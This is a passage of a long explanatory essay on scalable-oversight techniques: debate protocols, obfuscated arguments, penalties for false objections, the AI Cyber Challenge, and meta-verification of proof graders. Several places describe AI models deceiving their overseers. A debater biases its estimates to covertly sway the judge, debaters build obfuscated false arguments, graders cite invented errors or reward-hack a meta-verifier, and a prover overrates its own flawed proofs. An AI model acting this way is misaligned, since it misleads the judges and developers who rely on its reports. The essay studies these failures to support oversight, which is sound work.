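Computer scientists had already studied a similar problem, in which someone with a weak computer sends a calculation to several servers that may return different answers. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes methods that always identify the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

One way to do this is a bisection game, which repeatedly halves the part of the calculation in dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob run the same program of 1,024 steps on the same data but report different results:

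1. The judge asks each of them what the computer's memory contained after step 512.
2. If their records match, the disagreement began in the second half of the program. If the records differ, it began in the first half.
3. The judge does the same with the half that remains, so the number of steps in dispute falls to 512, then 256, then 128.
4. After ten rounds, one step is left. Alice and Bob agree about the memory before this step but not after it, so the judge carries out the step and sees who is right.

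If Alice ran the program correctly, Bob can't win with a false objection. In each round he has to agree with her record or commit to a different one, and he ends up defending a single wrong step. A dispute over a million steps takes only twenty rounds. Alice and Bob can also exchange short digital fingerprints of the program's memory, so the judge doesn't have to compare all of it.

The objector can also name the step directly. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and Bob loses if the step is right. For a calculation made of 1,024 simple logical operations, the judge reads 13 bits, of which ten identify the operation Bob chose, two are its inputs and one is its result. This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, since Bob must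 be able to find the error.

Many arguments depend on human judgement, which is less predictable than a computer program. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 protocol that allows for this. Alice estimates how likely each step is to come out a certain way. For example, she might say that people would call a summary accurate 70% of the time. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge collects many opinions about that step, and Bob wins only if Alice's estimate was off by more than a fixed tolerance.

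The tolerance prevents Bob from winning by objecting to a tiny error. With one choice of settings, the tolerance is 1 in 600, so Bob's objection to Alice's figure of 70% should fail if the true figure is 70.1%. But the judge would need millions of opinions to settle that one dispute, so nobody could run the protocol with people exactly as the proof describes it.

Holland and colleagues show that the tolerance also lets Alice bias her estimates slightly to convey information about an unrelated question without reducing her chance of winning. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. She could therefore defend a true answer and still influence what the judge believes about something else. Checking for biases that persist over several rounds would limit this but give the judge more work.

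### Errors that nobody can locate

These rules work because Bob has to commit to something the judge can check. Suppose he says instead that Alice's 100-step argument must contain an error, but he doesn't know where. His suspicion may be reasonable. If each step is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But to refute him, Alice would have to prove every step.

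A judge learns very little from checking a few steps. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If the judge checks ten random steps and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single error, the judge would have to check 95 steps.

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an "obfuscated argument", both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

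Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can pick some number X and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X.
- RSA-2048 has no factor between X and itself.

At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could always say which, she could find the factors. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about her argument, saying that the proof behind her quick test contains an error and that he doesn't know where it is either.

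In this case, the honest debater might convince the judge that errors in her proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones for the physics questions they studied. An expert may sense from experience that an opponent has chosen a needlessly messy approach, but she can't easily prove it to a judge who doesn't know physics.

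They also describe a general method for building these arguments. To defend a false conclusion, a debater picks another statement that has about a 50% chance of being true. He claims that the statement is true, and that if it is true, so is his conclusion. Exactly one of these claims is false. If the statement is true, the second claim is false, because the conclusion is false. If the statement is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met.

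The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater knows which half contains the error, whereas in the bisection game an honest player could work out what the memory should contain at every halfway point, so ten rounds were enough to find a wrong step among 1,024.

If the judge counts objections that don't locate an error, Bob can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. If the judge ignores them, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion. Treating an unrefuted argument as correct doesn't help, because neither debater can refute the other.

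Barnes and Christiano had no solution to obfuscated arguments. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to this problem among what developers would need before relying on debate to align a very capable AI system.

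### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. A 2026 revision with three more authors corrected an error in the main theorem. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find a mistake. He says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice, the prover, tries to show that his probabilities are wrong. The revised rules are as follows:

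1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that it is correct.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks her claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply a new probability for the larger claim, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
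4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim.
5. Once a claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains if she correctly said that Bob's probability was too high or too low, and loses if she got the direction wrong. The amount depends on how far his probability was from the truth.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible payments grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so that being caught in a lie later costs Bob more than he gained from it earlier. Suppose ρ is 4 and Alice breaks up her claim only once. She first receives 1/16 times the probability Bob assigns to her answer. She can then gain or lose up to 1/4 when he assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, and up to 1 when the judge decides.

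#### A false objection that fails

Suppose Alice correctly claims that most of the 90 studies of a drug show that it works, because 60 of them do. An honest Bob gives her claim a probability of 100%, and she receives 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest Bob says 0%, so she receives nothing at the start. Alice says that 0% is too low and lists the studies. Bob then has two main options:

- He can tell the truth about the studies. His probabilities now imply that Alice is right, so she gains 0.25.
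- He can stay consistent with 0% by claiming that at least 15 of the 60 favourable studies are wrong. The best he can do is spread the doubt evenly, giving each a 75% chance of being right. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. The judge confirms that the study is right, and she gains 0.25.

Either way, the false objection costs Bob four times as much as admitting that Alice was right.

#### A false objection that succeeds

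Now suppose Alice's argument is a chain of 100 correct steps, and her conclusion would fail if any one of them were wrong. Bob again gives her conclusion a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being right.

These probabilities are consistent with 0% for the conclusion, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. When the judge confirms the step she picks, she gains only 0.01. Bob would have lost 0.0625 by admitting that she was right, so he does better by making the false objection.

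To defend a true claim, Alice therefore needs a stable argument. In a ρ-stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

This has to hold even if the errors combine in the most damaging way. For the drug studies, ρ is 4, so 1% doubt about each study creates at most 4% doubt about the majority. For the chain, ρ is 100, so 1% doubt about each step can completely undermine the conclusion.

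Alice could still use the chain if the payments grew by a factor of 100. Bob would then lose 0.01 for a false objection but only 0.0001 for an honest admission. But such small differences are hard to detect in training. The number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of times Alice breaks up a claim.

#### Why an honest estimator doesn't need stability

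Suppose instead that one of the 100 steps really is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the same probabilities as before, but this time he is honest. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99. Her average gain is zero:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She would also gain nothing on average by saying that 99% is too high. She does better by giving a true answer and supporting it with a stable argument.

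In both versions of the chain, the judge sees a fragile argument and an opponent who says it contains one error. Prover-estimator debate favours the opponent in both cases. This protects judges from obfuscated arguments, but an honest debater can lose if every argument she can find for a true claim is fragile.

### Limits and replies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists and doesn't need vastly more computing power than the prover. But their construction uses the correct answers, so nobody could carry it out in practice. Developers would have to hope that training produces such an estimator. The computing power allowed for the estimator also grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a list, so the proof suits arguments that Alice breaks into a few parts at a time, not 100 as in the example.

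The guarantee against false arguments holds on average over many questions, not for every one. The guarantee for true claims also requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly. Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving said that a stronger or very different prover might be able to hide errors from Bob. Irving also agreed with a reader that systematic bias in human judgement was a big issue.

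According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. But a judge may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. Ten news articles that support a claim might all rely on the same press release, and a single error in that release could then overturn all ten.

Barnes praised the technical work but replied that it shouldn't much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes later added that the protocol doesn't seem to solve the examples in her original post with Christiano. They had wanted a way to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, not just to avoid being fooled, which a judge can always do by rejecting both. She also pointed out that stability rules out proofs in which every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead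 write such mathematical arguments as proofs that a computer can check, and save debate for evidence that requires judgement.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried unsuccessfully to train small language models with the protocol by having them debate questions about long passages of text. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed near 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In one transcript from a larger model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with its main claim.

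Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, but they say their results don't refute the theory. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The prover also struggled to break up claims sensibly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a capable model would respond to the same incentives.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

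*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a calculation. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ from the structure of her argument and her answers, without needing to know whether the answers are correct. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and they continue with that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide.

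Bob can't fabricate an objection about fragility, because anyone can repeat the calculation. The same number shows how likely he is to pick a false claim if Alice's conclusion is wrong:

| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies agree, and she needs a majority | 4 | At least 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and she needs a majority | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |
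| All 100 steps have to be right | 100 | At least 1 in 100 |

If Alice is honest and her argument is stable, she always wins, because every answer Bob can challenge is correct. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives guarantees for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

The random choice also saves a lot of checking. Suppose the limit is 4 and Alice breaks up her claim three times, into 90 parts each time. The full argument then has 729,000 final claims. If her answer is false, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing it in one debate, and about a 95% chance of exposing it at least once in 192 debates.

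These guarantees assume that the judge makes no mistakes about the final claims. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study people who do make mistakes when they check an AI model's argument, and point out that each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected.

In the example with 192 debates, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance of winning every debate if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of her correct answers. Allowing her a few losses would help only somewhat, because she would lose about two debates on average when honest, while a liar might lose only about five.

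Li and colleagues also prove that if the judge and an honest Bob can learn whether a step is right only by asking for human judgement, no change to the rules will let them check fragile arguments with only a few judgements. For the chain of 100 steps, the judge and Bob would need at least 90 judgements to reach the right verdict 95% of the time.

The bisection game avoids this limit because an honest player can redo the calculation and see where the records diverge. Debaters' expert knowledge might also lead them quickly to an error in some long arguments but not in others. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can distinguish these cases, so that a judge could trust a long, fragile argument when the debaters would have found any flaw in it.

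## What happens when critics must prove their claim or pay for being wrong?

The bisection game protects an honest debater by halving the dispute until the objector has to commit to one step that the judge can check. Few real disputes can be narrowed this way, but a judge can still make false reports less likely to succeed by demanding evidence that is easy to check, such as an input that crashes a program. A judge can also penalize critics for failed reports. Either change can make fabrication a net loss for the critic.

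### Evidence the judge can check

Maintainers can check an input that triggers a bug much faster than they can check a written description of the bug, as the reports to curl showed. Someone who made up the bug can't provide such an input.

A critic of written work can supply an exact quotation, but the quotation proves only that the words exist, not that they contain a mistake. CriticGPT's search method required a quotation in every comment, and some comments still described imaginary problems.

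### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, combined demonstrations with a penalty for errors. In the final in 2025, AI systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs, including curl, without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system could earn:

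- up to 2 points for an input that reliably crashed the program
- up to 6 points for a patch that fixed a flaw and passed the program's tests
- up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a bug report from another tool was true
- up to 7 points for correctly linking these items, with an equal loss for linking them wrongly

Points for the first three fell to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each team's score on each task by:

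1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions on that task that were accurate. The formula hardly affects a team that makes a few mistakes, but it takes most of the score from one that guesses constantly:

| Accurate submissions | Reduction in score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% |

Suppose a system has earned 16 points on a task from two crashing inputs and two patches, with no errors. One wrong patch would lower its score by less than 0.03 points, so another patch is worth submitting even if it has only a 1% chance of earning 6 points. After four wrong submissions, the next error would lower the score by about half a point, and a patch would need about an 8% chance of success to be worth submitting. The organisers wanted to deter brute-force guessing, and the rising penalty does this while barely penalising an occasional mistake.

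The accuracy penalty decided second place. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished 8.7 points behind the security company Trail of Bits. Without any accuracy penalties, Theori would have finished 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Trail of Bits (2025) had already suspected that the penalty explained its placing. Only 32% of Theori's patches were accurate, compared with 62% of its crashing inputs, so the penalty was mostly for bad repairs rather than invented flaws.

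Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later put that count at 25. The average task cost about $152. The organisers could test this work largely by running it, which would have been impossible if the systems had submitted only written descriptions.

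### What a demonstration leaves out

Requiring proof can exclude useful work. In the semifinal, a team had to supply its own crashing input to score for a patch. This disadvantaged teams that were good at repairing flaws but bad at triggering them, so the organisers dropped the rule for the final.

A demonstration can also fail when the flaw is real. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tried an input only once, saw no crash and discarded a valid proof.

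Proving that a flaw doesn't exist is harder still. The organisers sent the teams 13 bug reports, five of them false. Three teams relied mainly on matching a report to a crashing input, so they could confirm true reports but had no way to reject false ones. The overall winner, Team Atlanta, wrongly matched inputs to two of the false reports. Two other teams had a language model judge the reports, and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

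Automatic tests can also be too easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the inputs that caused crashes and asked it to repair the flaws. Experts found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed the program's behavior in ways the tests didn't cover.

Many flaws outside software cannot be demonstrated. Suppose a study with no comparison group reports that patients recovered after taking a drug. A critic can quote the description of the study, but the judge still has to understand why patients might have recovered without the drug. Motives are even harder to demonstrate. A critic can produce records showing that a director sold shares a week before bad news, but not what the director was thinking.

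If a journal paid reviewers only for errors that a computer could confirm, it would receive few invented errors, but reviewers would have a reason to check arithmetic and ignore problems such as a missing comparison group. The journal could instead start with reports that include a demonstration of the error and set aside some time for the rest.

### Deposits in blockchain disputes

Blockchain disputes show how a financial stake works when the judge is almost never wrong. An optimistic rollup processes transactions outside the main Ethereum blockchain to reduce the load on it. Someone then submits a claim to Ethereum about the result, such as each account's new balance. The claim takes effect unless someone successfully challenges it within a set period.

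In a typical design, the claimant and the challenger each post a deposit. They narrow their disagreement to a single step by bisection, and a program on the blockchain runs that step. The loser forfeits the deposit, and the winner usually receives part of it. An honest challenger can run the calculation before objecting, so posting a deposit carries little risk. A challenger who fabricates an error will lose the deposit as long as the claimant answers every move.

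An honest player who misses a deadline can lose despite being right. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) considers attackers who keep an honest player's moves off the blockchain until her time runs out. To make this harder, the major rollups allow about seven days for challenges, so even an undisputed claim takes about a week to become final.

An attacker can also lose disputes on purpose to delay a claim. Suppose the deposit is $10,000, each dispute takes a week, and the claimant can afford only one dispute at a time. With $1 million, the attacker can file 100 false challenges and hold up the claim for almost two years. He loses every dispute, but still profits if the delay is worth more than $1 million to him. The claimant would also need $1 million to answer all 100 challenges in the first week.

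*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes a way around this for systems built on Bitcoin. The honest side uses its winnings from each round of disputes to pay the deposits for the next, so it can roughly double the number of disputes each round. If the claimant in the example receives the loser's whole deposit, she can fight one dispute in the first week, two in the second and four in the third. She finishes all 100 in seven weeks without adding any money to her original $10,000 except her winnings.

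A larger deposit would make delay more expensive, but it would also exclude honest challengers. At $1 million per challenge, the attacker would have to spend $100 million on 100 disputes. But a customer with $50,000 in the rollup could not afford to challenge a false claim that wiped out her account.

Deposits can also leave honest critics with few false claims to catch. *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that these systems depend on at least one honest person watching for false claims. If deposits deter almost all false claims, someone who checks every claim may go years without winning a dispute, and may stop checking. The paper proposes random tests to keep checkers attentive.

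### A penalty that exists mostly on paper

American copyright law also penalizes false accusations, but the accuser posts no deposit. Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright holder can send a website a short notice demanding that it remove material. Removing the material promptly protects the website from liability for its users' infringement. Section 512(f) lets victims of a false notice sue for damages and legal costs, but only if the sender knowingly misrepresented something important.

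Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample of 1,826 copyright removal requests, drawn from more than 108 million sent over six months in 2013, nearly all to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the material was clearly not the work the sender claimed to be protecting. For example, a British music industry group reported a copy of the film *The House of Usher* as the work of the singer Usher. If the sample was representative, senders made this mistake in about 4.5 million requests.

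A larger share, 28.4%, were of questionable validity but not necessarily wrong. Some didn't identify the work or the allegedly infringing page clearly enough, and others may have targeted fair use, which US law allows without permission for purposes such as criticism. Software apparently generated all the requests in the sample, so many of the errors look like carelessness rather than deliberate fabrication.

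Requests about Google's image search were worse, with 70% raising serious questions about their validity. One person sent 53% of all the image search requests, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to about 36%. A single persistent critic can therefore have a large effect on the judge's error rate.

Google helped to fund the study, and Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample was mostly notices sent to Google. The rates may differ for small websites, which still review most notices by hand. But the study may also have missed some bad requests, because Google withheld some requests it had rejected and the researchers normally assumed that a request was valid if the material had already disappeared.

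TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search received more than five billion removal requests in 2025. That is about 23 times the 2013 rate. No comparable study shows how many of these were false, but websites reject very few. Microsoft reports that copyright holders asked Bing to remove about 255 million links in the first half of 2026, and that Bing accepted 99.71% of the requests. If 4.2% of the requests were badly mismatched, as in the 2013 sample, Bing must have accepted at least 93% of the mismatched ones.

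Websites have a strong reason to accept doubtful copyright takedown notices. A website that wrongly rejects one and loses in court may owe up to $150,000 for each work, but it usually owes nothing for wrongly accepting one. One company told Urban and colleagues that it risked the whole business every time it refused a notice.

#### Why victims rarely win

Section 512(f) poses little risk to the sender of a false takedown notice. Goldman (2026) writes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that victims win mainly by default judgment, which usually means that the sender never answered the lawsuit. Goldman blames a rule requiring victims to prove what the sender believed at the time (*In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”*).

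He describes a dispute between two YouTubers, one of whom had twice demanded the removal of the other's videos. The case went to trial, which is rare. In August 2025 the judge called it close, but found that the evidence fell "just short" of showing that the YouTuber who sent the demands had failed to consider fair use. It counted in her favour that she had searched Google for "fair use".

A federal court in Massachusetts has also held that a sender's sincere belief is enough, even if unreasonable. A public television station had sent three notices against 15 videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who used clips of city government meetings. YouTube temporarily disabled the group's account days before a local election. EFF, a digital rights organisation that represents the group, plans to appeal.

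A victim can win if the sender of a false notice confesses. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* describes a man who posed as an employee of the video game company Bungie and sent 96 false notices against its fans' videos. He admitted what he had done, and Bungie won.

The chance of having to pay matters as much as the amount. If one false notice in 100,000 led to a $50,000 judgment, the average penalty would be 50 cents per false notice. A company would save money by not checking its notices if each check cost more than 50 cents. Urban and colleagues recommend extending liability to reckless senders and setting fixed damages, so that victims don't have to prove a financial loss. A recklessness rule could reach senders who never check their notices and currently avoid liability because they don't know which ones are false.

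### When a stake works

Rollups and copyright notices differ in how reliably the judge exposes a false report and whether the critic then pays. The effect of these differences can be worked out from the critic's odds. Suppose a critic earns R if the judge accepts her report and loses a deposit D if the judge rejects it. The judge accepts a true report with probability s and a false one with probability f. If the critic thinks there is a probability p that the flaw is real, her chance of success is:

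a = ps + (1 − p)f

By the earlier profit condition, and ignoring the cost of writing the report, she will submit it only if:

D < R × a / (1 − a)

A fabricator knows that the flaw isn't real, so his chance of success is only f. The deposit should be too large for him but small enough for an honest critic. With a reward of $1,000, the limits are:

| True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Smallest deposit that deters a fabricator | Largest deposit an honest critic who is 60% sure will risk | Largest deposit an honest critic who is certain will risk |
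|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | $20 | $1,212 | $9,000 |
| 90% | 20% | $250 | $1,632 | $9,000 |
| 60% | 40% | $667 | $1,083 | $1,500 |
| 50% | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the judge is accurate, almost any sensible deposit works. The range of useful deposits shrinks as the judge gets less accurate, and no deposit works if the judge is no better than chance.

#### A critic who can disappear

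These figures assume that everyone whose report is rejected pays the penalty. Suppose the judge in the second row of the table charges the penalty after rejecting a report, and nine out of ten fabricators avoid it by abandoning their accounts. Fabricators still gain an average of $200 per false report, because 20% succeed. The judge rejects the other 80% but collects a penalty on only a tenth of those, or 8% of all false reports, so the penalty has to exceed $2,500 to deter fabricators.

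An honest critic who uses her real name will always have to pay. If she is 60% sure of a flaw, she has a 62% chance of success, because the judge also accepts some false reports. Her average result is:

0.62 × $1,000 − 0.38 × $2,500 = −$330

She therefore stays silent, although she is more likely to be right than wrong. With this penalty, only critics who are more than about 73% sure will report anything. Six in ten of the suspicions that critics like her keep to themselves are correct.

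Collecting the money in advance solves this problem. A deposit just over $250 deters the fabricator, since he can't get it back by disappearing, and the honest critic can expect to gain about $525. But she needs to have the money for the deposit, and with a $1 million reward, the same odds would require $250,000. Even small payments can be impractical, as curl's maintainers argued when they decided against a fee.

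The judge can also protect uncertain critics by keeping the deposit only if a report is plainly baseless, much as Athens fined only prosecutors who won very few votes. This works if the judge can tell a reasonable mistake from an invention. Otherwise, a fabricator can get his deposit back by making his reports look reasonable.

### Reputation as a stake

A critic without money can risk her reputation instead. Suppose a bounty platform examines reports from trusted researchers first, and this earns one of them an extra $300 a month. If the platform would remove her trusted status for a fabricated report, and regaining it would take a year, she risks losing $3,600 by fabricating one.

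As with curl's banned reporters, this stake is worthless if a reporter can open a new account and get the same treatment. The platform therefore has to make newcomers wait longer or limit how many reports they can send. These restrictions also affect honest newcomers, some of whom may have found serious flaws.

YouTube's experience suggests that restricting access reduces abuse. Google's *Transparency Report* says that more than 6% of the videos reported through YouTube's public copyright form in the second half of 2023 were targets of abusive requests, which reviewers rejected as probably false claims of ownership. That rate was more than ten times the rate for YouTube's other copyright tools, which are more restricted. Part of the difference may come from choosing trustworthy users rather than from their fear of losing access.

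A good reputation doesn't guarantee careful work. In the 2013 data, 95.4% of requests came from members of a Google programme for frequent senders with a record of accuracy, yet the sample still contained many errors. Urban and colleagues cite research by Daniel Seng, who found that Google complied with 96.2% of requests from these trusted senders, slightly below its overall rate of 97.5%, and with less than 86% of requests from three of them. Membership gives senders a reason to be careful only if they can lose it for making too many mistakes.

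### What does an AI model have to lose?

Developers can penalize an AI critic in training by giving it a lower score when the judge rejects its objection. This discourages false objections only if the score is lower than the one for reporting no flaw. If a rejected objection and an honest "no flaw found" both score zero, the model loses nothing by objecting. Subtracting one point from both wouldn't help, because the two scores would still be equal.

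Kenton and colleagues' critic, Bob, faced this problem because a weak objection that won two of the eight votes earned him 0.25, while a concession earned nothing. If the developers also deducted 0.3 whenever he objected and Alice still won at least six votes, the weak objection would score −0.05 and he would do better to concede. But a correct objection that won only two votes would also score −0.05, so Bob would learn to keep quiet about real errors that the judge doesn't understand.

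A model in training can't run out of money, and it can't avoid a penalty by opening a new account, because training changes the model itself. The main difficulty is therefore the judge's accuracy. If the judge is easy to fool, the penalty falls on unconvincing objections, whether or not they are false. The model can then improve its score either by finding more real flaws or by describing imaginary ones more persuasively.

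Large penalties also discourage a model from objecting when it is unsure. If an accepted objection scores 1, silence scores 0 and a rejected objection scores −1, objecting is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. If a rejected objection scores −3, the chance must be above 75%. A model that rarely succeeds early in training may stop objecting before it has learned to find real flaws.

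Developers could reduce this problem by having the model state how likely each flaw is to be real. One common scoring rule sets the penalty to the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a real flaw and 0 for an imaginary one. If a flaw is 60% likely to be real, the average penalty is 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.40 for saying 100% and 0.60 for saying 0%. The model therefore does best by reporting its actual estimate, which the user can use to decide which suspected flaws are worth checking. Developers would still need to reward finding flaws separately, since this rule alone doesn't reward the model for looking for difficult ones.

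After training, a lower score doesn't affect a model unless developers train it again, but the people who run it can still have something to lose. In the AI Cyber Challenge, three teams built systems that could submit a patch without first finding an input that crashes the program. All three teams delayed these patches and limited how many their system could send. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and factored in how well its earlier patches had done. The accuracy penalty gave the teams a reason to add these restrictions, which they did without changing the language models they used.

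## Who checks the critic, and how strict should the check be?

A penalty for false objections works only if someone can tell which objections are false. Developers can't ask an expert to read every critique a model writes during training, so some train a second model to check the critic. The second model can be wrong too, and its users still have to decide what level of confidence it needs to dismiss an objection.

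### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the proof grader for DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), it first rewarded the grader only for giving the right grade: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. This discouraged the grader from marking down sound proofs, but it could still give a flawed proof the correct low grade and justify it by citing an error that didn't exist.

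Shao and colleagues closed this loophole in four steps:

1. They trained a first version of the grader on grades alone.
2. Mathematicians scored the analyses it wrote. An analysis received 0 if every error it named was false, 0.5 if only some were, and 1 if all of them were real and the grade fitted them.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give the same scores as the mathematicians.
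4. They trained the grader again, with the meta-verifier's score as part of its reward.

The new reward was:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. R_score is 1 minus the distance between the grader's grade and the expert's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. Take the earlier example of a proof that an expert graded 0.5 because of a gap in its third step, and suppose that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

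| Grader's response | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades it 0.5 and names the gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grades it 0.5 and names the gap and an imaginary error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grades it 0.5 and names only an imaginary error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grades it 1 and names no errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because R_score and R_meta are multiplied, a correct grade can't compensate for invented reasons. If they were averaged, the response that named only an imaginary error would still have earned 0.5.

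The meta-verifier is instructed to give full marks to any analysis that names no errors, even if the proof is obviously wrong. It can therefore catch errors the grader made up, but not errors it missed. Without R_score, the grader could earn the full reward by approving every proof.

After the second round of training, the average quality score of the grader's analyses had risen from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were as accurate as before. An average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of analyses were entirely false or that 30% mixed real errors with false ones, so it doesn't show how often the grader invented errors. A bigger problem is that the meta-verifier produced both averages, and the grader had just been trained to score well with it. Part of the gain may therefore come from false objections that the meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians' ratings from before and after the training would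 be stronger evidence.

Kong and colleagues scored reasons more reliably, because their meta-verifier could compare each analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof. It agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. The eleven models' average score on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points when reasons counted as well as verdicts, so right verdicts with faulty reasons are common. But in their training experiment, rewarding good reasons hardly reduced the number of sound proofs that a checker rejected.

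Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to make the model that writes proofs more honest about its own work. That model had tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found errors in them. In the new training, 76% of the reward came from the proof's grade and 24% from the model's criticism of the proof. A model that wrote a worthless proof could still earn 0.24 by accurately explaining its flaws, but earned nothing by rating it correct.

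### Labelling proofs by vote

As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to find the remaining errors. Shao and colleagues replaced their grades with a vote:

1. The grader analyses a proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an error m times. The analysis is valid if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest grade are valid, the proof receives that grade.
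4. If no analysis contains a valid error, the proof receives a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

For example, let n be 8 and k be 2, and suppose that all the analyses that report errors give the same grade. Suppose also that each analysis of a sound proof has a 2% chance of naming a false error that the meta-verifier confirms, and each analysis of a flawed proof has a 27% chance of naming a real error that it confirms. The results would be:

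| | Labelled sound | Set aside | Labelled flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Flawed proof | 8% | 24% | 68% |

If one valid analysis were enough, the vote would label 15% of sound proofs as flawed.

These figures assume that the analyses make independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they all come from one model. Kong and colleagues' proof checker wrongly rejected 18.6% of valid proofs in a single pass. They then ran eight passes and accepted a proof only if all eight approved it. Independent errors would have raised the rejection rate for valid proofs to about 81%, but it rose only to 20.6%. The passes must have rejected mostly the same proofs, so a majority vote among them would correct few of these mistakes.

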